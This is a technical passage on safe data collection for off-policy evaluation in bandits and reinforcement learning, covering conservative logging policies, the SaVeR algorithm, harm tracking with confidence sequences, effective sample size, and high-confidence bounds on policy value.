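Without any upper bound on the costs, the limit is even stricter. The condition $\sum_a\mu(a)c(a)\le(1+\varepsilon)\sum_a\pi_0(a)c(a)$, where $\pi_0$ is the baseline policy, must then hold for every possible set of non-negative costs. That requires $\mu(a)\le(1+\varepsilon)\pi_0(a)$ for every action, since a single action might account for all of the cost. If the baseline always takes the same action, no other action is allowed, so some upper bound on the costs is needed.

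### Logging policies that are safe for any rewards

A behaviour policy that stays fixed for the whole run is easier to operate than one that changes every round. Zhu and Kveton (2021), in *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning*, add that averages from adaptively collected data can be badly biased. They look for a fixed policy that earns at least $(1-\alpha)$ times as much as the baseline whatever the mean rewards are, as long as these lie between 0 and 1. The condition for this is

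$$\mu(a)\ge(1-\alpha)\,\pi_0(a)\quad\text{for every action } a .$$

If μ gave one action less than its minimum probability, that action might be the only one with a reward, and μ would then earn too little. Conversely, a policy that meets all these minimum probabilities earns enough for any non-negative rewards.

Companies often follow the baseline most of the time and otherwise pick an action at random. This is safe but can waste samples. Suppose the baseline's probabilities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and α is 0.2. The minimum probabilities are then 0.08, 0.24 and 0.48, which leaves 0.2 to distribute. Zhu and Kveton give it to whichever action currently has the lowest probability, so the first action rises to 0.24, and then the first two rise together to 0.26. The best safe mixture of the baseline with uniform sampling gives 0.205, 0.315 and 0.48, so its rarest action gets about a fifth fewer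 samples than under Zhu and Kveton's method.

Water-filling provably maximises the smallest action probability within the limit. This is the right goal for estimating every action's reward about equally well, but it is generally not the best one for evaluating a particular policy.

Wan, Kveton and Song (2022), in *Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison*, keep the same minimum probabilities but aim for a precise importance-weighted estimate of the difference between the target policy and the baseline. The variance depends on the unknown rewards, so they replace the rewards and noise with upper bounds and minimise

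$$\sum_a\frac{\big(\pi(a)-\pi_0(a)\big)^2}{\mu(a)} .$$

In their example, the baseline has probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and the target policy has 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The table gives this sum for several collection policies, with α = 0.2 where there is a limit.

| Collection policy | Probabilities | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline only | 0.40, 0.10, 0.50 | 1.13 |
| 80% baseline, 20% target | 0.34, 0.16, 0.50 | 0.83 |
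| Best policy within the limit | 0.32, 0.28, 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Best policy without a limit | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.36 |

Taking the third action doesn't help estimate the difference, but the limit still requires the policy to take it 40% of the time, because it might be the only action that yields any reward.

Wan and colleagues prove that no single policy has the lowest variance for all possible rewards, so their design is optimal only for the upper bound. Their paper also gives a formula for evaluating a single target policy without a limit, $\mu\propto\pi\,(q^2+\sigma^2)$, which omits the square root in the least-variance formula. Substituting this μ into the variance formula always gives exactly the variance of running π, so the omission removes the whole benefit.

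Earlier data can loosen the limit. If the logs give confidence intervals for the rewards, μ can go below an action's minimum probability and make up the loss with actions known to be good. In one of Zhu and Kveton's examples, the baseline takes two actions with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and the logging policy must earn at least 90% as much. Without reward information, the logging policy can take the first action at most 28% of the time. If the estimated rewards are about 1 and 2, it can take that action 33% of the time, and if the estimates are reversed, an even split is safe. The usual mixture of the baseline and uniform sampling takes the first action only 23% of the time, so it needs 43% more data than the 33% policy to estimate that action's reward equally well.

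### SaVeR's switching rule

Mukherjee and colleagues apply the allowance to policy evaluation in episodes with several steps. SaVeR, short for Safe Variance Reduction, assigns each episode an expected *constraint value* $V_c$. The paper often calls this a cost, but higher values are safer. If $\mu_i$ is the policy for episode $i$, the limit is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}V_c^{\mu_i}\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\,k\,V_c^{\pi_0}\quad\text{for every } k ,$$

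where α is the *risk parameter*. Putting a limit on damage into this form takes a conversion. Take the earlier baseline with an expected cost of 2 per episode and a tolerance of 10%, and suppose the worst possible cost is 50. With 50 minus the cost as the constraint value, the baseline has a value of 48, and α has to be 0.2/48, or about 0.4%.

SaVeR knows the baseline's constraint value and estimates the others from the data. It subtracts a margin β from each estimate, which gives a cautious estimate of the allowance, $\hat Z$. In a run of $K$ episodes, it chooses each episode's policy as follows:

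- If $\hat Z$ is negative, run the baseline policy.
- If $\hat Z$ is zero or more and the run is still in its first $\sqrt K$ episodes, run an exploration policy that tries all the actions π might take.
- Otherwise, run the variance-reducing policy, which allocates samples by noise as in ReVar, using estimated noise levels with a margin added.

The exploration phase is there because the variance-reducing policy rarely takes actions with little noise, so it might never learn whether they are safe.

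The margin is $\beta=T\sqrt{\ln(SAn(n+1))/N}$ for $S$ states, $A$ actions, $T$ steps per episode, $n$ steps in the whole run and $N$ samples of a given action in a given state. This margin is very cautious. With one state, three actions and 1,000 single-step episodes, an action still has a margin of 0.39 after 100 tries, on a scale where constraint values might run from 0 to 1. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take about 1,490 tries, more than the 1,000 steps in the whole run.

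In another respect, SaVeR's rule isn't cautious enough. It checks only the allowance left over from earlier episodes, whereas Conservative UCB also accounts for the next one. The allowance starts at zero, so SaVeR begins exploring before it has built any up. If the baseline's value is 0.5, α is 0.25 and the first exploratory episode has a value of 0, the run falls 0.375 below the limit and needs three baseline episodes to return to it. Including a lower bound on the next episode's value in the check would fix this.

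### When the limit rules out the best design

Mukherjee and colleagues use a three-action example to show that a safety limit can make the ideal design unreachable. The target policy takes each action a third of the time, and α is 0.25.

| Action | Constraint value | Noise variance | Ideal share of samples | One safe allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5 | 0.001 | 5.6% | 5% |
| Second | 0.75 | 0.001 | 5.6% | 47% |
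| Third | 0 | 0.25 | 88.8% | 48% |

The average constraint value has to be at least 0.375. If only the baseline action offsets the third action, the third can have at most 25% of the samples. The second action offsets more, which raises the limit to 50%. The paper's proof splits the samples 37.5%, 25% and 37.5%, and is wrong that the third action can't have a larger share. The conclusion still holds, because the ideal share of 88.8% is above that 50% limit.

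Safe evaluation can still work in such a problem, which Mukherjee and colleagues call *intractable*. With $n$ samples, the ideal allocation has a variance of $0.035/n$ and the safe one in the table about $0.060/n$. Sampling in the target policy's proportions, which is also safe here, gives $0.084/n$. The limit reduces precision a good deal, but a designed policy still does better than π.

Their *tractability condition* is meant to exclude such cases. Let $d$ be the fraction by which the worst possible policy's constraint value falls short of the baseline's, and $C_\sigma$ the share of the run that the informative policy needs. The condition in the paper is

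$$\sqrt n\;\ge\;\frac{d/\alpha}{C_\sigma d/\alpha-1},\qquad\text{with } C_\sigma d/\alpha>1 .$$

The printed condition appears to result from an algebra mistake. The derivation starts from the correct requirement that the total shortfall stay within $\alpha n$, but later divides by a negative number without reversing the inequality. The three-action example has $d=1$ and $C_\sigma=0.888$, so it meets the printed condition from the third sample onward, although the paper presents it as intractable. The original requirement suggests a simpler condition for long runs, $C_\sigma d\le\alpha$. The example fails this condition because $C_\sigma d=0.888$ and $\alpha=0.25$.

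### How quickly the error falls

The main theorem compares SaVeR with an oracle that follows the same switching rule but knows the true noise levels. SaVeR's error exceeds the oracle's by an amount that shrinks as $n^{-3/2}$, up to logarithmic factors. On-policy collection has an error proportional to $1/n$, usually with a larger constant than the oracle's, so its excess shrinks only as $n^{-1}$. If the run is 100 times as long, SaVeR's percentage excess over the oracle falls to about a tenth of what it was, while the on-policy percentage stays the same.

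Mukherjee and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order $n^{-3/2}$ on the excess error when π takes all actions equally often, so no algorithm could improve on this rate. The bound increases with the numbers of states and actions and includes a hardness factor, the square of $1+(V_c^{*}-V_c^{\pi_0})/(\alpha V_c^{\pi_0})$, where $V_c^{*}$ is the constraint value of the informative policy. This factor is hard to interpret because it gets smaller at first as the informative policy becomes less safe. Both results assume the tractability condition, so they need a corrected version of it.

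The guarantee for SaVeR is also weaker than it appears from the rate. It compares an upper bound on SaVeR's error with an upper bound on the oracle's error, and both bounds contain the same very large term of order $1/n$. In the 15-state tree from the SaVeR simulations, that term is more than a million times the ideal error. The theorem therefore does not show how close the two actual errors are.

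A related theorem bounds the number of episodes in which the estimated allowance is negative. The bound grows in proportion to $n$, so it doesn't show that violations become rare. It mostly describes how often SaVeR has to use the baseline.

### Simulations

Mukherjee and colleagues compared SaVeR with a "safe on-policy" method, which runs π when the allowance permits and the baseline otherwise. The two bandit tests also included Wan and colleagues' design. They report the errors only in plots.

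In the first bandit test, the baseline action has a mean reward of 0.5 and a second action has 0.9, both with almost no noise. Ten other actions have means of 0.02 to 0.03 and a noise variance of 40. The constraint values equal the mean rewards, and π takes the ten noisy actions 20% of the time in total. SaVeR had a lower error than both other methods and used almost all of its allowance, while the others left much of theirs unused.

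A calculation from these figures shows why the choice of fallback matters. With α = 0.25, the value in the tree and grid tests, the noisy actions can fill about 26% of the rounds if only the baseline action makes up for them, and the variance falls from $8/n$ under π to about $6.1/n$. If the second action makes up for them, they can fill 60%, and the variance falls to about $2.7/n$. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute their result to SaVeR's frequent use of the second action, but the rule as written falls back only on the baseline. Wu and colleagues suggest falling back on whichever action has the highest lower confidence bound, which would use an action like the second once the data show that it is good.

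The other bandit test used ratings of 30 films over 8,000 rounds, and SaVeR again had the lowest error apart from the oracle. In both tests, SaVeR averaged the rewards while Wan and colleagues' method weighted them, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the collection policy rather than the estimator.

The sequential tests used a 15-state tree, set up like the one in the ReVar test, and a 4 × 4 grid. In both, SaVeR stayed within the limit and its error eventually matched the oracle's. But the program could get the baseline's exact value without running an episode, which isn't possible in a real plant. The paper also describes the noisy actions as having "high-cost means". Under the paper's own inequality, that would make the most informative actions the safest, although the paper calls them unsafe elsewhere.

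### What the assumptions leave out

The analysis assumes known transition probabilities, a deterministic baseline, and normally distributed noise in the rewards and constraint values. For a cooling plant run by fixed rules, it is realistic to assume a deterministic baseline but not known transition probabilities. If those probabilities are unknown, the design also has to allow for randomness in the next state. Crashes are far from normally distributed, but Mukherjee and colleagues say the algorithm itself works for any bounded rewards and constraint values.

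The error results also apply only to trees, where only one path leads to each state. In the grid, SaVeR used the tree formula as an approximation, as ReVar did. The approximation worked there, but one small grid is weak evidence that it would work for a plant with 50 sensor readings.

A limit on expected values also allows very bad runs. With α = 0.1, an operator could choose at random before the run either to follow the baseline throughout, with probability 0.9, or to earn nothing. The expected total would meet the limit after every round. Conservative UCB and SaVeR are designed to rule this out by keeping the allowance non-negative with high probability, but that allowance still sums mean values rather than actual outcomes. If the limit permits an average of five crashes in 100 episodes, the chance of eight or more is about 13%.

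*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) gives health care and investment as areas where losses beyond the baseline may be unacceptable "with certainty". *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) also takes a stricter approach, applying the limit in every round so that earlier good rounds can't make up for a bad one. When its safety estimates don't yet justify a bolder choice, the algorithm takes the baseline action with a small random change. This works for actions that can be varied gradually, such as setting a water temperature, but not for a choice between two separate machines.

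*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) avoids the need to design a safe policy by hand, though it aims to learn a better policy rather than evaluate a fixed one. It fits a behaviour policy to logged steps that never reached an unsafe state. The fitted policy can still leave the safe region when it runs, so the method learns only from the existing data and doesn't use that policy to collect more.

*Prudent-Banker* (2026) deals with rewards that can change arbitrarily and feedback that arrives late. Its algorithm estimates the total delay and restarts a phase when the actual delay exceeds that estimate, whereas Conservative UCB makes no such adjustment. In a plant, wear may show up only weeks after the action that caused it, and until then an allowance based on the damage reported so far is too high.

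## Checking a collection run before, during and after

Every design for a behaviour policy μ relies on estimates of action values or costs, and these may be wrong. An operator can catch many of the errors with a few checks, most of which are easy to run. But an estimate can be badly wrong without showing either of two common warning signs, a high sample variance and a low effective sample size.

### Before the run

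The operator first writes down the half-width $h$ that the decision requires and the total harm allowed during the run. In the crash example, where π crashes the equipment in 1% of episodes, suppose $h$ is 0.5 and the limit is 20 crashes. The least-variance policy would exceed the limit, with about 31 crashes. A policy that crashes in 10% of its episodes would cause 17 on average, but would still have nearly a one-in-five chance of causing more than 20. If no candidate meets both requirements, the operator has to relax one of them before starting.

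Logs can provide the variance and cost of each candidate. For a single decision, suppose a policy $\mu_0$ produced $N$ logged episodes with rewards $R_i$ and costs $c_i$. Then

$$\hat V(\mu)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\pi(A_i)^2R_i^2}{\mu(A_i)\,\mu_0(A_i)}-\hat J^2,\qquad \hat C(\mu)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\mu(A_i)}{\mu_0(A_i)}\,c_i ,$$

where $\hat J$ is the logs' own estimate of π's value. The run then needs about $(1.96/h)^2\,\hat V$ episodes, and multiplying that by $\hat C$ gives the expected harm. Both formulas are weighted averages, so a few logged episodes can dominate them. If removing the five most heavily weighted episodes changes the ranking of the candidates, the logs can't support the choice.

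*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that evaluating π requires logs only of the situations π gets into. Finding the best policy requires more. A cost limit also requires accurate cost estimates wherever μ often goes. No single number measures whether the logs are good enough. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila and Krishnamurthy, 2026) says that the right notion of coverage is unclear even in the classic linear setting, and proposes a new one for a standard algorithm.

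A practical way to test the logs is to use them to predict the value and cost of a policy whose results are already known, such as the current controller. The logs fail if the prediction is off by more than $h$, if they lack an action that π takes regularly, or if the fitted model predicts nearly the same outcome for every action.

Next, the operator fixes the collection policy μ and has the controller record each action's probability as it draws the action. The operator can test the recording in a short trial by recomputing the probabilities from a stored copy of μ. Any mismatch between the recorded and recomputed probabilities is a reason not to start collection.

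The last step is to decide what to run if a check fails. The target policy π is the natural fallback if its harm is acceptable, because it needs no estimates and all its weights are 1. If π's harm is unknown, the fallback should be the baseline policy, even though it may provide little information about π.

### Whether a yes-or-no answer is enough

Often the only question is whether π's value is above some threshold, such as the known value of the current policy. Ariu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Testing in Markov Decision Processes*, work out how much data this takes. They consider every alternative set of transition probabilities $q$ that would reverse the answer. Each sample of an action in a state provides evidence against $q$, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true next-state distribution and the one under $q$. If a share $\omega(s,a)$ of the samples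 goes to each pair and the test may be wrong with probability δ, the expected number of samples for small δ is at least about

$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\min_q\sum_{s,a}\omega(s,a)\,\mathrm{KL}_{s,a}(p,q)} .$$

The alternative that is hardest to rule out therefore determines how much data the test needs.

If total rewards are normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$ and the value differs from the threshold by Δ, the same reasoning gives $2\sigma^2\ln(1/\delta)/\Delta^2$ episodes. In the three-action example, π has a value of 4.6 and a variance of 20.44. With δ = 0.05, testing whether the value is above 3 takes roughly 48 episodes, compared with 314 for estimating it to within ±0.5. But if the threshold is 4.5, the test takes about 12,000 episodes.

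A test therefore needs few samples when the gap is large, though nobody knows the gap beforehand. The number of samples needed for an estimate depends on the accuracy the analyst chooses. *Adaptive Exploration for Multi-Reward Multi-Policy Evaluation* (Russo and Pacchiano, 2025) estimates values in every state to within a set error, and halving that error quadruples the number of samples.

Ariu and colleagues' algorithm reaches the lower bound as δ goes to zero, but we can infer little from this about a test at 95% confidence. Its stopping rule requires an amount of evidence that depends on both δ and the size of the problem. With five states, five actions and 100 samples of each state-action pair, the required amount is about 429, and only 3 of that comes from δ = 0.05. The method also assumes that the tester can sample any action in any state at will, which is possible in a simulator but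 not in a cooling plant. The experiments had two, three and five states and used a simplified version of the algorithm that the theory doesn't cover. This version needed fewer samples than the one competing method, which Ariu and colleagues had adapted from a different task.

### Tracking harm during the run

If the limit is on total harm, the operator can add up the harm from each episode. A limit on expected harm per episode needs a statistical test, because a few bad episodes may be due to chance. The test also has to remain valid when the operator checks it after every episode.

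Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, provide a method that can do this. Scale the costs to lie between 0 and 1, and let $m$ be the limit on the expected cost. Start with a score of 1 and after each episode multiply it by

$$1+\lambda\,(c_i-m),\qquad 0\le\lambda<1/m .$$

As long as the expected cost is at most $m$, the score doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, however often the operator checks the score.

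Suppose the limit is a crash in 10% of episodes, and λ is 20/9. Every crash triples the score, and every episode without a crash multiplies it by 7/9. Three crashes in the first three episodes bring the score to 27 and trigger the fallback. If the real crash rate is 30%, the fallback starts after 20 to 25 episodes on average, with about seven crashes. A larger λ triggers the fallback sooner when the crash rate is very high, but can miss moderate rates.

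### Tracking the weights

The *effective sample size* is the usual summary of how unevenly the weights are spread. For episode weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$ it is

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} .$$

The effective sample size is $n$ when all the weights are equal and close to 1 when a single weight dominates. If 99 episodes have a weight of 0.5 and one has a weight of 50, the effective sample size is 3.9, and the largest weight makes up about half of the total. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) describes a stricter measure, 1 divided by the largest weight's share of the total, which is 2.0 here. *Efficiency versus Robustness under Tail Misspecification* (2026) records both the effective sample size and the largest share as warning signs.

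Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace the effective sample size formula to a series of approximations and find that it is often a poor guide to an estimator's precision. The formula approximates how many samples from the target distribution would be as precise as the weighted estimator, but it ignores the rewards and cannot exceed $n$. It therefore can't show that a designed policy gives more precise estimates than π. In the two-action example (rewards of 1 and 10), every episode collected under the least-variance policy gives the exact value, yet the effective sample size is only 58% of $n$.

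A low value is therefore not necessarily a bad sign for a designed policy, and it makes more sense to track how much of the estimate comes from the largest weighted rewards.

The average weight is a useful check because it should be close to 1 at every step if coverage is full and the probabilities are recorded correctly. If μ takes the two actions equally often but the log records probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the weights average 0.875. After 400 episodes, that is four standard errors below 1, which is strong evidence of a recording error.

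### When the data hide the variance

None of these statistics is reliable if μ takes an important action too rarely. In the two-action example, suppose again that μ has a probability of 0.001 of taking the action that gives a reward of 10. A run of 500 episodes then has a 61% chance of never including that action. If the action is missing, every episode gives an estimate of 0.9, although the true value is 1.9.

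The sample variance is zero in such a run, although the true variance is about 997 per episode. The effective sample size is 500, the maximum, because all the weights are equal. If μ takes the action once, the estimate rises to 2.9, and if twice, to 4.9. No run of this length can give an estimate close to 1.9.

In *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015), Chatterjee and Diaconis show that a small estimated variance is necessary but not sufficient for an accurate estimate. They prove that an estimate will probably pass a test based on its estimated variance by some sample size that depends only on the chosen tolerance, however different the sampling and target distributions are.

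Their rule of thumb for the sample size, the exponential of the average log weight under π, doesn't help here either, because it gives 1.4 episodes. The full theorem, which *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates, has an extra term for weights far above the average. With that term, the theorem guarantees a roughly correct average weight only for samples of at least about 6,900 episodes.

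The average weight does hint at the problem in this example, since it is 0.9 instead of 1 because the missing action accounts for 10% of π's probability. It is more reliable to calculate, before the run, how many times μ is expected to take each action, by multiplying the number of episodes by μ's probability for that action. For the missing action, the expected count is 0.5, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once would require about 3,000 episodes. If the expected count is below about ten for an action that might matter, the operator should raise μ's probability of taking it or use a defensive mixture.

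### Stopping early

A plain average is unbiased if the number of episodes is fixed in advance, but generally biased if the decision to stop depends on the results. In the two-action example, consider a run of π that stops if the first episode gives 10, and otherwise collects one more episode and averages the two. The expected estimate is 2.3 instead of 1.9, because a first episode of 10 counts in full while a lower one is averaged with another.

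Stopping for safety can cause a much larger bias. If an operator runs π in the crash example for up to 100 episodes but stops at the first crash, the average is about −3.5, although the true value is −0.01, because an early crash ends the run before enough ordinary episodes have balanced it.

The operator can avoid this bias by changing the policy instead of stopping. If the alarm goes off after 23 of 170 planned episodes, the operator can run π for the remaining 147. The average over all 170 is still unbiased because each episode's policy was fixed before the episode began. This doesn't work if the fallback policy lacks coverage or if any further harm is unacceptable.

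Ordinary confidence intervals also lose their guarantee when the final sample size depends on the data. Waudby-Smith and colleagues describe an analyst who finds an interval inconclusive, collects more data and computes it again. With normally distributed data and ten evenly spaced checks, at least one of the ten 95% intervals misses the true value about 19% of the time.

A *confidence sequence* solves this by giving an interval after every episode, with a probability of at least 95% that all the intervals contain the true value. The analyst can then stop at any time and use the latest interval. The guarantee covers only the interval, so the average at the stopping point may still be biased. The analyst can also use a confidence sequence to decide whether the true value is above or below the threshold, stopping the run as soon as the whole interval lies on one side.

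### Building the interval after the run

The survey *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes ordinary intervals, such as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, as reaching their stated coverage, but that relies on large samples. When a run contains too few of the largest weights, the estimate and its estimated standard error are both too low. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) similarly objects to Student's t intervals because the variance is itself an importance-sampling estimate. In the hidden-variance example, the ordinary 95% interval contains the true value in only about 39% of runs.

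Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, derive a lower limit that holds for any number of episodes fixed in advance. It requires non-negative rewards. They replace every weighted total reward above a cut-off $c$ by $c$, which can only lower the average. With $\bar Y$ and $\hat V_Y$ as the mean and sample variance of the truncated values, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

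$$J(\pi)\;\ge\;\bar Y-\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V_Y\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} .$$

A low cut-off lowers the average too much, and a high one makes the last term large. The cut-off mustn't depend on the data used in the formula, so Thomas and colleagues choose it using a twentieth of the episodes and apply the formula to the rest.

They tested it on 100,000 episodes of a simulated car that has to climb a hill. One episode's weighted total could in theory exceed a billion, though the largest observed was about 316 and the average was 0.191. Their lower limit was 0.154. The best of three older methods gave 0.055, and Hoeffding's inequality, which depends on the largest possible value, gave −5.8 million.

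In a second test, on a simulator of a company's website, the researchers needed two million episodes to show that a new advertising policy was better than the old one. The improvement they could guarantee was small, so they collected three million more episodes and recomputed the limit, then computed it a third time after running the new policy. Each limit holds with 95% confidence, but because the three 5% chances of error can add up, the confidence that all three hold is only guaranteed to be at least 85%.

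A lower limit is sufficient to decide whether π is good enough, but it doesn't show how good π might be. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021) notes that the same truncation doesn't give a valid upper limit, because cutting off large values lowers the average.

Waudby-Smith and colleagues get both limits from the score used above for harm. They build on *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) and also allow μ to change during the run. Scale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1. For every candidate value $v$, multiply the terms

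$$1+\lambda\,(w_iR_i-v),\qquad 0\le\lambda<1/v,$$

and rule out each $v$ whose product reaches 40. Doing the same with $w_i(1-R_i)$, which averages one minus the value, gives the upper limit. Each limit fails with probability at most 1/40. The paper covers single decisions, but an episode's total reward and total weight can take the place of $R_i$ and $w_i$.

In the hidden-variance run, the ordinary interval has zero width at 0.9. With λ set to half its maximum, this method gives an interval from 0.89 to 2.01, which contains the true value of 1.9. The upper limit allows for the missing 10% of π's probability earning the highest possible reward, so the analyst has to know what that reward is. If rewards could be as high as 20, the upper limit would be 3.13.

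This property also helps when an action is too dangerous to take at all. Thomas and colleagues prove that their lower limit remains valid without coverage, and the same argument applies to both limits from Waudby-Smith and colleagues. Suppose the analyst in the crash example knows that rewards always lie between −100 and 1. With enough data from a behaviour policy that never crashes, the analyst can conclude that π's value is between −0.01 and 1.00. Getting an interval of about the same width (±0.5) by running π takes about 15 crashes. The range from the crash-free data becomes much wider if π takes the dangerous action more often or the worst possible loss is larger.

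In simulations by Waudby-Smith and colleagues, a version of their interval for a fixed number of episodes was narrower than Thomas and colleagues' interval. Their basic method assumes that π's value stays constant, and its interval no longer contained the true average when they changed the value abruptly after 1,000 rounds. They also provide a version for the average value so far, which suits a plant that wears down during the run.

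*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* suggests that a narrow interval centred above the current policy's value indicates safe deployment. Requiring the interval's lower limit to be above that value would be better. The reward interval also doesn't measure the harm π does, so the analyst should compute a second interval from the weighted costs.

### Choosing how to collect the data

| Situation | Way to collect the data | Reason |
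|---|---|---|
| Good logs | Run π with a baseline learned from the logs. Use a designed policy with a cost limit if some actions have much noisier outcomes than others. | The baseline lowers the variance without changing the harm per episode. A design mainly adds precision when the noise differs between actions. |
| Poor logs | Run π if its harm is acceptable, and learn a baseline from the early rounds for use in later ones. | Wrong cost estimates could push a designed policy over the harm limit. Running π requires no estimates. |
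| Doubtful simulator | Use the simulator to shortlist designs, test them in a small pilot, and run π for a randomly chosen 10% of episodes. | The mixture keeps every weight at or below 10. It doesn't limit harm, so the costs have to come from the pilot. |
| Harm concentrated in the informative actions | Run π with a baseline, or take the harmful actions only moderately more often. Consider a yes-or-no test. | Sampling these actions more shortens the run but may not reduce total harm. A clear yes-or-no answer can take far fewer episodes. |
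| Unsafe target policy | Run the baseline policy, adding only those of π's actions that are known to be safe. Report a lower and an upper limit. | An exact estimate would require taking the dangerous actions. The limits remain valid without them if the range of rewards is known. |
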